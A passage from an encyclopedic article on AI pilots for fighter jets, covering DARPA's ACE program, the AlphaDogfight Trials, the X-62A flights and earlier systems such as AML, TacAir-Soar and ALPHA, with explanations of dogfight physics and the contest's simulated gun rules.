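# Flight testing of AI pilots, from the AlphaDogfight Trials to the X-62A

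## Dogfights, flight testing and the aims of DARPA's program

Air Combat Evolution (ACE) is a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. DARPA began it in 2019 to develop artificial intelligence that can fly a fighter in combat, and to find out how far pilots would trust it. The AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI programs flying simulated F-16s, came before the main program, in 2019 and 2020. In December 2022 ACE's software flew a real jet, the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 that belongs to the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. Nine months later the X-62A flew mock combat against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA announced the flights in April 2024 in *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace*.

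### How a dogfight works

A dogfight, formally called within-visual-range combat, is fought between aircraft close enough for their pilots to see each other. Each pilot maneuvers to aim weapons at the other. A fighter's gun fires more or less straight ahead, so the best position is behind the opponent, where a pilot can aim and the opponent cannot shoot back. Pilots call this position the control zone, according to *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), an account of the contest by the team that ran it at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). An attacker in the control zone can counter any defensive maneuver and keep control of the fight.

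Air forces teach dogfighting as a set of basic fighter maneuvers, which students practice one against one. A U.S. Air Force training manual sorts them by how the fight starts. In an offensive start, the student sits behind the other jet and tries to stay there long enough to shoot. In a defensive start, the other jet is behind, and the student has to spoil its pilot's aim and then escape or gain the advantage. In a high-aspect start, the two jets fly at each other and neither has the advantage. Aspect is the angle from which a pilot sees the other aircraft, measured from its tail, so directly behind is zero and head-on is 180 degrees.

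A head-on fight begins at the merge, when the two jets pass each other. Two jets that each fly at 500 miles per hour close at 1,000, or about 450 meters per second, leaving very little time to aim before the pass. Each pilot then has to turn around, and *Here Are The Basic Fighter Maneuvers Fundamentals You Need To Understand Dogfights* (The Aviationist, 2020) describes two patterns that can result. If each pilot turns across the other's tail, the jets chase each other around two separate circles. In this two-circle or "rate" fight, the jet that swings its nose through more degrees per second gains ground. If one pilot turns the other way, both jets curve toward the same side, share a single circle and come back nose to nose. In this one-circle or "radius" fight, the jet with the tighter turn wins.

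Speed limits both. In a level turn at $n$ g (lift equal to $n$ times the jet's weight), a jet flying at speed $v$ changes its heading at the rate

$$\omega = \frac{g\sqrt{n^2-1}}{v}$$

and flies a circle of radius $r = v^2/(g\sqrt{n^2-1})$. At nine g and 300 meters per second this comes to about 17 degrees per second and a radius of about a kilometer. At nine g and 200 meters per second the jet turns about 25 degrees per second, and the radius drops below 460 meters. So slower is better, but only down to a point. The lift that a wing can produce falls with the square of the speed, and below a certain speed, the corner speed, the jet can no longer pull nine g at all.

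Staying at the corner speed is the hard part. An F-16 without heavy stores can pull nine g, according to UOAF's *Air-to-air basic tactics*, a guide for flight-simulator players, but it loses speed very fast while doing so, because a hard turn creates more drag than the engine can overcome. Pilots count speed and height together as energy, since a jet can dive to gain speed or climb to store it. Per unit of weight, the energy is

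$$E_s = h + \frac{v^2}{2g},$$

where $h$ is altitude, and it changes at the rate $P_s = v(T-D)/W$, with $T$ for thrust, $D$ for drag and $W$ for weight. John Boyd, an Air Force fighter pilot, and the mathematician Thomas Christie built a theory of fighter performance on this bookkeeping. A jet that slows from 300 to 200 meters per second in a turn has spent the equivalent of some 2,500 meters of height. If the turn ends in a shot, the pilot made a good trade. If it doesn't, the pilot is now slow in front of an opponent who may not be.

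In beyond-visual-range combat, pilots find each other with radar or other sensors and fire long-range missiles before either can see the other aircraft. Turning tightly matters less than detecting the opponent first, timing the shot, and not revealing too much by switching on a radar. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) lists fuel and weapons, careful use of sensors, and risk among the things a fighter pilot may have to balance, and recommends more research on beyond-visual-range scenarios and on cooperation between aircraft. When DARPA (2026) announced a later flight test, James Valpiani, who managed its follow-on work until July 2026, still spoke of "many hard questions" about the performance and trustworthiness of AI in beyond-visual-range combat.

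### Written rules and learned behavior

Most software that flies aircraft follows rules that people wrote, as did some of the practice opponents that APL built for the AlphaDogfight Trials. Under one rule, the aircraft flew straight at its opponent at maximum speed if the opponent was more than ten miles away and less than 60 degrees off the nose. A more elaborate program recognized the state of the fight and picked a scripted response, so that when an opponent closed in from behind, it could slow down sharply and make the opponent overshoot. Engineers tuned the numbers by hand. Gorton and colleagues describe how developers usually build such programs: they interview expert pilots, turn the answers into a model of how a pilot behaves, and then write the model as code. This process is slow, and knowledge tends to get lost between the steps.

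A machine-learning program develops its behavior through training instead of following rules written by people. It is typically a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations that turns numbers describing the fight (distances, angles, speeds) into flight commands. Each layer of the network combines the numbers using adjustable weights, and training changes the weights until the commands work well. In reinforcement learning, probably the most common method for programs of this kind, the program adjusts its behavior by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. A program that receives the state of the fight and issues flight commands is called an agent.

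Daniela Rus, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew the contrast in a DARPA video that The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* covered. Written rules are powerful under the right conditions, she said, but need a group of experts to produce them, while machine learning does well where conditions change too quickly for anyone to state clear rules. A dogfight against a human, who may do anything at any moment, is a good example of the latter. (Rus also described machine learning as the analysis of historical data, which fits reinforcement learning poorly, since an agent that trains in simulation makes most of its data as it goes.)

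This gain makes flight testing harder. Test pilots work through a list of test points, each a particular maneuver at a particular speed and altitude. Engineers predict what the jet will do, the pilot flies the point, and the team moves to a more hazardous one only if the prediction held. When an agent follows written rules, an engineer can read the code and work out which rule will apply. A neural network's rationale for its actions is implicit, as Gorton and colleagues put it, so an engineer can inspect every weight and still not know why the agent rolled left.

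Flight testers therefore kept machine learning out of flight-critical systems, those whose failure can cause the loss of the aircraft. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that such use had been "historically prohibited" because of the high risk and the lack of independent control, meaning a separate way to take back the aircraft. He cites no regulation, so the phrase may describe settled practice as much as a written ban. Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School in 2024, said in the DARPA video that neither civil nor military authorities had a pathway for certifying machine-learning agents in flight-critical systems, a claim that is easier to check. He attributed this to the difficulty of understanding and verifying the agents.

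Kohler also calls the software non-deterministic. Some learned agents do choose their actions partly at random, but a network with frozen weights that always takes its highest-scoring action will issue the same command every time it receives the same inputs. The main difficulty for testers is inputs that nobody has tried, which a dogfight produces constantly. The X-62A didn't remove that problem, but its safety pilot and automatic monitors could each disengage the software and take over at any time, so a wrong command would not necessarily cause an accident.

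### What ACE set out to do

DARPA announced the program on May 8, 2019, and wrote in *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019) that dogfights "should be rare in the future". The agency chose them as a challenge problem, a concrete task that forces progress on a broader difficulty, in this case trust. It gave two reasons for the choice, neither of which depends on dogfights deciding future wars. First, fighter pilots learn to dogfight early in their training, which DARPA described as a crucible for performance and trust, so a pilot who has watched software handle a dogfight might believe that it can handle other things. Second, a dogfight has a clear objective and a measurable outcome, and the aircraft's physical limits restrict what can happen, which makes it convenient for training and scoring software.

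DARPA's larger aim was to change the pilot's job. *ACE*, the program's web page, describes a human setting the overall strategy and choosing the targets and perhaps the weapons, while software handles the maneuvering. One pilot could then direct several uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit, as what DARPA calls a mission commander. The agency tied this to mosaic warfare, its term for replacing a few very expensive aircraft with a mix of crewed jets and cheaper uncrewed ones that commanders can recombine as needed. The program planned to build trust in the software in close combat before moving on to beyond-visual-range engagements.

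DARPA split the work into four technical areas:

- agents that can fight, alone and then in small teams
- ways to measure and calibrate pilots' trust, so that their reliance on the software matches how well it performs
- extension of both to larger battles with many kinds of aircraft
- the aircraft and equipment for full-scale experiments

DARPA wrote of both calibrating trust and increasing it, and Tim Grayson, who directed the DARPA office in charge, spoke in 2020 of "teaching humans to trust autonomy". The two aims are in some tension, because a pilot who already relies too much on the software needs to learn to trust it less.

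The program had three phases, in which agents would fight in simulation, then fly small uncrewed aircraft, then fly full-size jets with a safety pilot aboard. The fights would also grow from one against one to two against one and two against two. Dan Javorsek, the first program manager, said in 2019 that the scenarios would get harder only after pilots were confident in how the software handled "bounded, transparent and predictable behaviors". DARPA (2020) scheduled the full-size flights for 2023 and expected to use L-39s, jet trainers that the aerospace company Calspan would supply.

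When the X-62A became available, the ACE program skipped its planned phase with small aircraft. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE by then, estimated in DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that this saved a year or more. Johns Hopkins APL reported in 2021 that it had been moving algorithms onto small aircraft of its own, so the intermediate step was not skipped entirely. A small drone is cheap to lose and carries nobody, so going straight to a full-size jet with people inside made the program rely much more on the safety pilot and the automatic monitors.

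### Who took part

Eight teams competed in the AlphaDogfight Trials, which were related to ACE but not formally part of it (DARPA, 2019). For ACE itself, DARPA hired nine contractors, who are listed here with the other main participants.

| Organization | Part in the work |
|---|---|
| DARPA | Funds and manages ACE |
| Air Force Test Pilot School, Edwards Air Force Base | Operates the X-62A; helps to measure pilots' trust |
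| Air Force Research Laboratory | Joined the first X-62A flights with DARPA and the school; helps to run the follow-on programs |
| Johns Hopkins APL | Built the simulator for the AlphaDogfight Trials and ran them; coordinates ACE's experiments |
| Boeing, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, physicsAI | Develop the agents |
| SoarTech | Develops measures of trust and cockpit displays |
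| Dynetics, Lockheed Martin | Study how the agents scale to larger battles |
| Calspan | Supplies L-39 jets; supports X-62A operations |
| University of Iowa | Flies L-29 jet trainers with sensors that record pilots' physical responses |

Shield AI, a company that makes software for uncrewed aircraft, bought Heron Systems in 2021 and took its place in the program. The competing agents that flew the X-62A in December 2022 came from Shield AI, EpiSci, physicsAI and APL, and APL also coordinated the experiments. Lockheed Martin had a second role too, working on the X-62A's flight controls.

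### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

The later dates involve two Air Force efforts that followed ACE. Project VENOM converts ordinary F-16s so that AI agents can fly them, and the Collaborative Combat Aircraft program is buying uncrewed jets to fly with crewed fighters. The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights* describes the simulated team fights of 2021. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) covers the secretary's flight, and EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* covers the X-62A tests of April 2026. The entries on uncrewed jets use Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026) and ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*.

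- May 8, 2019: DARPA announces ACE.
- September 30, 2019: The AlphaDogfight Trials kick off.
- November 19, 2019: The first trial opens at APL.
- January 28, 2020: The second trial opens at APL.
- May 18, 2020: The teams meet in an extra online round.
- August 18–20, 2020: APL hosts the final online.
- November 11, 2020: DARPA names the five developers of ACE's agents.
- February 2021: Agents fly simulated dogfights in teams.
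- June 14, 2021: The Air Force renames its NF-16D test jet the X-62A.
- December 2022: ACE's agents fly the X-62A for the first time.
- January 2023: The Test Pilot School hosts a simulator event on trust.
- September 2023: The X-62A flies mock dogfights against a crewed F-16.
- April 1, 2024: One of the first F-16s for Project VENOM reaches Eglin Air Force Base, Florida.
- April 17, 2024: DARPA and the Air Force announce the 2023 dogfights.
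- May 2024: Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall's ride in the X-62A makes the news.
- August 2025: General Atomics' uncrewed YFQ-42A makes its first flight.
- April 2026: The Test Pilot School runs two test programs, HAVE HEAT and HAVE HOLIDAYS, on the X-62A.
- June 2026: General Atomics and Anduril win production contracts for Collaborative Combat Aircraft.
- July 2026: Anduril's uncrewed YFQ-44A fires a missile.
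- July 16, 2026: DARPA announces flights of a VENOM F-16 under an AI agent's control.
- October 2026: An F-22 pilot directs a YFQ-44A in flight.
- November 2026: The YFQ-42A fires a missile.

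## Automated fighter pilots before 2019

In the late 1960s NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia was building a simulator in which two pilots could fight each other. Each pilot would sit in a cockpit inside a 40-foot sphere, where projectors displayed the sky, the ground and the other aircraft. Langley's engineers expected variation in the pilots' performance to make it hard to tell whether one aircraft design was better than another. They wanted an opponent that always fought the same way, so NASA hired Decision Science, a company in San Diego, to program one.

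### Adaptive Maneuvering Logic

*An Adaptive Maneuvering Logic Computer Program* (Burgin, Fogel and Phelps, 1975) describes the company's program. The team first considered copying how pilots learn, by listing classical maneuvers and the situations that call for each. But such a program would have needed rewriting for every new aircraft, and the textbooks were too vague to turn into code. In one, students read that they should use a certain maneuver "when it becomes apparent" that they can't stay inside the defender's turn. Fighter pilots also told the team that they rarely finish a classical maneuver, because the other pilot reacts.

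The Adaptive Maneuvering Logic (AML) works with much smaller pieces of flight. At regular intervals it goes through four steps:

1. It fits a curve through the opponent's last three positions, recorded about a second apart, and extends the curve two to four seconds into the future.
2. It calculates where its own aircraft would be by then under each of several trial maneuvers. A trial maneuver is a combination of bank angle, g and thrust.
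3. For each trial maneuver it answers 15 yes-or-no questions about the predicted situation, such as "Is the opponent in front of me?" and "Can the opponent not see me?"
4. It adds up the answers and flies the maneuver with the highest total.

If $q_i(m)$ is 1 when maneuver $m$ earns a yes to question $i$ and 0 when it earns a no, the total is

$$V(m) = \sum_{i=1}^{15} w_i\, q_i(m).$$

Users can change the priorities by adjusting the weights $w_i$. For example, setting the weights of the missile questions to zero once the jet has fired all its missiles makes the program seek a gun shot. Usually every weight was one, so AML counted the yes answers, and nobody had tried systematically to find better weights. AML received the opponent's position but not its speed or attitude. It estimated the attitude from the curve of the opponent's flight path, usually to within 20 degrees.

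In the first tests against pilots, in 1972, AML's aircraft moved jerkily, sometimes flew too slowly to maneuver, and occasionally stopped reacting and flew straight ahead. After making fixes, the team tested AML again in December 1973, with both sides flying simulated F-4s. Against a Navy pilot with about 150 F-4 missions over Vietnam, AML won nine fights, lost four and drew two. Against a NASA engineer who had probably flown more F-4 fights in that simulator than anyone else, it won ten, lost three and drew one.

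A win meant spending more time than the opponent in an advantageous position, not scoring a kill. Five of the 15 fights against the Navy pilot ended early because the pilot's aircraft went into a spin. Burgin and colleagues had modeled the performance of AML's aircraft but not its handling, so spinning was probably a danger only for the human. On the other hand, the 1973 version used only 12 simpler questions, and it often gave its opponent an advantage by pulling out of dives too early.

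Hankins (1979), in *Computer-automated opponent for manned air-to-air combat simulations*, partly tested the objection about handling by running one version of the program with a very complete aerodynamic model and another with a simple one. Both "competed extremely well against highly trained U.S. fighter pilots". NASA continued to fund improvements, some of which Burgin and Sidor (1988) report in *Rule-Based Air Combat Simulation*. Langley engineers who worked on a later system were less impressed with the tactics. They judged that most of the effort on AML and similar programs had gone into modeling the aircraft rather than into the logic that chose what to do.

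### TacAir-Soar

AML's only task was to fight one opponent at a time. Training exercises need simulated pilots that can fly a patrol, take orders and work with a wingman, and that behave enough like people that trainees don't learn to spot them as machines and exploit their habits. Researchers at the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California began building such pilots in 1992. They called the program TacAir-Soar, after Soar, a general system for modeling human reasoning.

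A Soar program holds a list of current facts and a large set of if-then rules. When the facts satisfy a rule, that rule proposes an action, and other rules rank the proposed actions. If the top-ranked action is too broad to carry out in one step, Soar makes it a goal and repeats the process to choose actions that achieve it, until it reaches one the aircraft can perform directly.

Suppose a simulated jet is on patrol with missiles that reach 20 miles, and its radar picks up a hostile aircraft 40 miles away. (The numbers and rules are made up.) One rule calls for an intercept if a hostile aircraft approaches the patrol area, and another ranks intercepting above patrolling. Intercepting is too broad to carry out directly, so it becomes a goal. Under that goal, a rule calls for closing the distance if the target is out of missile range. That is still too broad, so a further rule works out a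 heading that will cross the target's path, and the jet turns to 070 degrees. At 20 miles the condition for closing no longer holds, and a rule for firing takes over. If the target instead turns for home at 30 miles, the reason for the intercept disappears, so Soar drops the intercept and every goal under it, and the jet returns to its patrol.

An engineer can see why the jet turned to heading 070 by reading the program's stack of goals. But people have to write all the rules, and the program has no sensible response to a situation they didn't think of.

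*Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) describes TacAir-Soar's largest trial, a continuous 48-hour training exercise called Synthetic Theater of War 1997. TacAir-Soar flew all the U.S. fixed-wing aircraft. The exercise tested whether the software could keep many simulated aircraft behaving plausibly for two days, but did not measure how well it would do in a dogfight. TacAir-Soar had also fought expert pilots in simulation, but under constrained conditions. SoarTech, one of ACE's contractors, grew out of this work.

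### Approximate dynamic programming

AML scored each maneuver by where the two jets would be within seconds, so it could undervalue a climb that gave up a good position but might win the fight half a minute later. The last of its 15 questions, which compared the energy of the two aircraft, partly corrected for this.

Dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, deals with the problem directly. It gives each state of the fight a value that already takes into account everything that may follow. Gorton and colleagues give the equation that these values satisfy:

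$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\big[R(s,a) + \gamma V^*(s')\big].$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ an action, $R$ the immediate reward and $T$ the probability that the next state will be $s'$. The factor $\gamma$, usually just under one, makes later rewards count for less. A program with the right values needs to look only one step ahead, because the value of the next state already accounts for the rest of the fight.

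The values are difficult to find because even a flat fight between two aircraft takes eight numbers to describe: two coordinates, a heading and a bank angle for each. If each number can take 20 values, a complete table has $20^8$ entries, or about 26 billion. Approximate dynamic programming calculates values for a sample of states and fits a formula that estimates the rest. It then repeats the calculation, using the new formula on the right-hand side of the equation, until the estimates settle. People still choose the reward, but they don't have to specify any tactics.

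In 2010 McGrew and colleagues applied the method to one-against-one dogfights in two dimensions, in their own simulator. They also flew it indoors on small uncrewed aircraft, so unlike AML, TacAir-Soar and ALPHA, it had to control aircraft with real inertia and delays. But a two-dimensional fight leaves out the trade between height and speed.

### ALPHA and genetic fuzzy trees

ALPHA became the best-known of these systems when news spread in 2016 that it had beaten a retired Air Force colonel. Psibernetix, which Nick Ernest founded after his doctorate at the University of Cincinnati, began building it with the Air Force Research Laboratory in May 2015 to play the enemy in simulated training fights. *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) describes a program with a structure designed by people and details learned in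 training. Ernest had used similar methods in an earlier program for uncrewed aircraft, which he presented in *Learning of Intelligent Controllers for Autonomous Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles* (2014).

Its basic part is the fuzzy rule. An ordinary rule needs a sharp line, so an enemy at 9.9 miles might count as close and one at 10.1 miles as not close. A fuzzy rule uses degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Say that "close" is fully true within 5 miles, fully false beyond 15, and falls steadily in between. An enemy at 8 miles is then close to degree 0.7. If the same enemy is pointing at us to degree 0.4, the rule "if the enemy is close and pointing at us, the danger is 90 percent" applies with the smaller of the two numbers, 0.4. Another rule, "if the enemy is not close, the danger is 10 percent", applies with strength 0.3. One common way to combine them is a weighted average:

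$$\frac{0.4 \times 90 + 0.3 \times 10}{0.4 + 0.3} \approx 56 \text{ percent}.$$

ALPHA calculates a number of this kind, which its developers call defensiveness, for each of its aircraft against each threat. It uses the number to plan evasive maneuvers and decide when to fire a missile in self-defense.

A fuzzy system needs a rule for every combination of its input categories, so the number of rules grows very fast as inputs are added. ALPHA calculated defensiveness from five measurements: distance, the altitudes of both aircraft, and the threat's bearing and turning rate. With three categories for each, a single system would need $3^5 = 243$ rules. ALPHA instead used a tree of small linked systems. One combined the distance and the two altitudes into an "effective range", and another combined that with the other two measurements, which took only $27 + 27 = 54$ rules. The reduction mattered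 much more for ALPHA as a whole, which had over 150 inputs, but a tree can miss cases where two measurements in different branches matter together.

A genetic algorithm then tunes the tree. It creates a population of candidate controllers with different rules and different boundaries for words like "close", tests each one, and builds the next population from the best, with some random changes. Psibernetix's variant, EVE, flew every candidate in a separate copy of the Air Force's AFSIM simulator. The candidates first fought an older Air Force program and later fixed versions of ALPHA. They gained points for kills and lost them for misses, for losses, and for how defensive each aircraft was throughout the fight, so a controller that won safely scored higher than one that barely survived.

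Ernest and Cohen describe a tactic that came out of this process and the advice of expert pilots. One ALPHA aircraft fires a missile from a distance at which the enemy can escape only by turning a particular way. A second aircraft, waiting on that side, then fires two missiles. Its launch computer calculates that the enemy could easily evade them, because it doesn't account for the first missile blocking the best way out.

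### The fights against Gene Lee

ALPHA's opponent was Gene Lee, a retired colonel who had been an air battle manager, an officer who directs fighters from the ground or from a radar aircraft. He had also graduated from the Air Force's weapons school and taught adversary tactics. ALPHA flew four aircraft against two, beyond visual range, so these were not dogfights. The opposing side had longer-range missiles and a radar aircraft, and ALPHA had neither. ALPHA's sensor data included noise, and the program was not told in advance how many enemies it faced.

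Lee easily beat the program that the Air Force laboratory had used before. Against the mature version of ALPHA, he tried repeatedly but never scored a kill, and he lost his aircraft every time after long fights. He called it "the most aggressive, responsive, dynamic and credible AI" he had seen.

ALPHA's strong result against Lee is thin evidence of how it would perform more widely. Ernest and Cohen don't report how many fights Lee flew, and they left formal results to later publications. Lee was also one of the paper's six authors. After an early version of ALPHA held its own only with heavy losses, he helped develop the tactics he later flew against. The human side was outnumbered two to one, and the controls may have been a handicap as well. Psibernetix let people fly against ALPHA in-house through a simple interface with "a modest, but reasonable, amount of control" over two aircraft,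 but the paper doesn't specify whether Lee used the same one.

Ernest and Cohen trained the program ALPHA on a cheap desktop PC and ran it on one processor core, where it updated its decisions about 154 times a second. WVXU, a public radio station in Cincinnati, claimed more than they did, reporting that ALPHA "has beaten the Air Force" with the processing power of a $35 computer. Ernest was more careful on the radio, calling it "a very high-tech controller for a very specific problem".

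Another claim in the ALPHA paper got much less attention but matters more for flight testing. ALPHA's rules translate into formal logic, so a program can check whether they satisfy a given requirement for every possible starting condition at once. For a learned controller, this would do much to solve the testers' problem of inputs that nobody has tried. The paper presents such proofs as possible but lists no requirement that was proved for ALPHA.

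### How the four compare

| System | Where its behavior came from | Information it received | Opponent | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML | Hand-written questions and weights; maneuvers calculated in flight | Opponent's position | Navy pilot, NASA engineer, later other fighter pilots | Simulator |
| TacAir-Soar | Hand-written rules | Simulated battle, plus orders and messages | Other forces in a large exercise | Simulation |
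| Approximate dynamic programming | Learned values, hand-chosen reward | State of both aircraft | One opponent | 2D simulation and small indoor aircraft |
| ALPHA | Hand-designed tree, trained rules, expert advice | Noisy sensor data | Software, then Gene Lee | Simulation |

No two of these systems fought the same opponent or used the same scoring, so their records can't be ranked. AML won 19 of 29 fights against two people who knew the F-4 well, while ALPHA's undefeated record came against one person in a lopsided scenario. Later research was also hard to compare, as Gorton and colleagues found when they surveyed 24 groups of studies. No more than three groups had used the same simulator, and many had built their own.

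They also found that pilots in simulators still mostly fight predictable opponents, which instructors have to control manually to give trainees the practice they need. By then three-quarters of the groups were using neural networks. The AlphaDogfight Trials provided a single simulator and one set of rules, which the earlier work had lacked, so that teams could fight each other and then a human pilot.

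## Rules, contestants and results of the AlphaDogfight Trials

The AlphaDogfight Trials gave eight teams less than a year to build an agent that could win a dogfight in a simulated F-16. Johns Hopkins APL ran the contest to find out whether software could learn close air combat at all, whether DARPA could attract companies that rarely work for the military, and whether a contest would speed up the research. DeMay and colleagues answer yes to all three questions, though the contest provides the strongest evidence on the first.

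### Teams and events

DARPA picked the teams in August 2019, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials Competition, Final Round*. They were Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. One of the firms had four people, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), and The War Zone's *AI Claims “Flawless Victory” Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight* (2020) reported that Heron had 30 employees. There was no prize money, but the winner got an old flight helmet that had belonged to Dan Javorsek, the program manager, with the winning company's logo added. Six of the eight teams later worked on ACE.

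DARPA's announcement of the results dates the first event to October 2019, which is almost certainly a mistake. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Go Virtual for Final Event* (2020), published less than three weeks earlier, gives November 2019, and DeMay and colleagues give November 19.

The first event, in November, was an exhibition. The agents flew simulated F-15s, according to The War Zone, and switched to the F-16 for the second event in January 2020, where the organizers ranked the teams for the first time. At both events the agents fought only programs that APL had written. They struggled simply to fly in November, but by January their flying "looked a lot like basic fighter maneuvers" to Javorsek's pilots, he told Aviation Week (*DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*). When the pandemic delayed the final, APL added an online round in May, in which the agents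 fought each other. The teams practiced once more in July.

APL's own opponents ranged from a target to a serious fighter:

- Zombie flew straight and level at a fixed speed, like a cruise missile.
- Rosie made small changes of altitude and speed on a timer.
- BUD FSM, which picked scripted responses, stood in for a novice pilot.
- AlphaMav0 trained by fighting earlier versions of itself, with no human examples, and stood in for an expert.

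Before the first event, APL gave the teams its own agents to train against, and it kept updating them. A good score against Zombie or BUD FSM therefore partly measured how well a team had prepared for an opponent it already had, so the fights between the teams' agents are better evidence of combat skill.

### The simulator and its gun

APL built the contest on JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft moves and rotates from the forces acting on it. An agent could set the aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle up to 50 times per simulated second. Many earlier studies had let agents choose from ready-made maneuvers or had used much simpler models of flight. In the contest, agents had to work the controls themselves and could not pull more g than the F-16 model allowed.

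The simulated gun was far simpler than the simulated aircraft. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2023) gives its rules. The paper was written mostly by members of the Lockheed Martin team, with Javorsek as a co-author. An agent damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree-wide cone extending from the agent's nose. Aviation Week's "1-deg. cone" is probably the same cone measured from its center line. The cone is about 105 feet across at 3,000 feet and 35 feet across at 1,000 feet, roughly the wingspan of an F-16.

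At a distance of $d$ feet, the damage per second was

$$D = \frac{3000 - d}{2500}.$$

The damage rate is 1 per second at the closest permitted distance and falls to 0 at the farthest. With full health set to 1, an agent that holds its aim from 2,000 feet behind its opponent does $1000/2500 = 0.4$ of damage per second and needs 2.5 seconds for a kill. A kill takes 1.25 seconds at 1,000 feet and ten seconds at 2,750 feet.

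Head-on, the distance changes too quickly for this sum. If both jets fly at 500 miles per hour, they close at about 1,470 feet per second and cross the whole firing zone in 1.7 seconds. An agent that keeps its aim throughout does a total of

$$\int_{500}^{3000} \frac{3000-d}{2500}\,\frac{\mathrm{d}d}{v} = \frac{1250}{v} \approx 0.85,$$

where $v$ is the closing speed. So one perfect pass takes away about 85 percent of the opponent's health, and if the two jets close at less than 1,250 feet per second, it kills. An agent could win this way without ever getting behind its opponent.

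The agents did not have to decide when to fire. Ben Bell, who led the development of Heron's agent, told Aviation Week that data for learning when to pull a trigger are "really sparse", and the cone made such data unnecessary. Because there were no shells, an agent could aim straight at its opponent, whereas a pilot with a real gun has to aim ahead of a moving target.

A jet lost when its health reached zero or when it dropped below 1,000 feet, the contest's artificial floor. If neither happened within 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

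### The final

The final ran online from August 18 to 20, 2020. On the first day, each team fought five APL opponents. On the second day, all eight teams fought each other, with 20 fights per pairing and starting positions that ranged from offensive to defensive. The top four advanced to a knockout round on the third day, which also had 20 fights per match but used neutral starts, in which neither side had the advantage.

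| Match on August 20 | Fights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin v. PhysicsAI | 20 | 13–2 |
| Heron v. Aurora | 20 | 17–2 |
| Heron v. Lockheed Martin | 20 | 16–4 |
| Heron v. the F-16 pilot "Banger" | 5 | 5–0 |

Five fights in one semifinal and one in the other ended without a kill, because either time ran out or a jet flew below the altitude floor. One of the four finalists crashed three times that day, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*.

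Heron's agent, call sign Falco, turned straight toward its opponent and fired on the way in. Lockheed Martin's agent usually didn't survive the first head-on exchange, although Heron's often had little health left afterward. Pope and colleagues found that their Lockheed Martin agent had landed seven percent more shots than Heron's, but from farther away, where each did less damage. Inside 800 feet, Lockheed Martin's agent tended to break off and maneuver for the next exchange, while Heron's kept closing in. Under the damage formula, about 23 percent of the damage available in a head-on pass comes between 800 and 500 feet. When Lockheed Martin's agent survived the first exchange, it generally gained the better position and kept it.

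Bell attributed the result to aim. He said that when the jets pointed at each other, the nose of Lockheed Martin's jet drifted out of the one-degree cone for fractions of a second, and Heron's agent built up its lead in those moments. Lockheed Martin's team also blamed its training, in which it had given both jets ten times the normal health. The team said this had taught its agent to prioritize the next exchange over finishing the current one.

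### Five fights against Banger

DARPA withheld the human pilot's name and gave only his call sign, Banger. He flew F-16s for the District of Columbia Air National Guard, had more than 2,000 hours in the jet, and had graduated from the Air Force's advanced F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. He sat in a chair with replica controls and wore a virtual-reality headset. All five fights began from neutral positions at varying altitudes.

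Falco won the first four rounds quickly. The Aviationist's *Let’s Forget The Hype And Talk About The AI vs Human Pilot* (2020) describes precise gun kills from in front, often at the first merge. Banger started by flying the way the Air Force had taught him and then adapted. Between rounds, he told the audience that "standard things we do as fighter pilots are not working" (Pressman, *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here’s who won*, 2020). When he dodged a head-on attack, the agent twisted around behind him. Still, he survived longer in each round, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*.

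In the fifth fight Banger climbed and dove hard instead of turning in the same plane as the agent, and he survived the early merges. Then he took the fight down, hoping the agent would follow him into the floor. Heron's agents had hit the floor in almost half of their defensive fights in the earlier trials, but Heron had spent the months before the final fixing that weakness. The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020) describes Banger pulling nine g and diving to 13,000 feet, where the agent briefly couldn't get its nose low enough to shoot. Within seconds it was behind him again, and it killed him from just inside 3,000 feet. Banger never hit the agent in any of the five fights, and the whole match took about ten minutes.

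Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course five fights to none at the same event. They write that it won by taking aggressive shots from the front and side and exploiting the pilot's mistakes. They don't name the pilot, and DeMay and colleagues describe only Heron's match. If the report is right, Heron's win was not a fluke of one unusually accurate agent. But both matches used the same simulator and the same gun, so the second sweep doesn't show how much the simulator and gun contributed to the first.

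### What favored the agent

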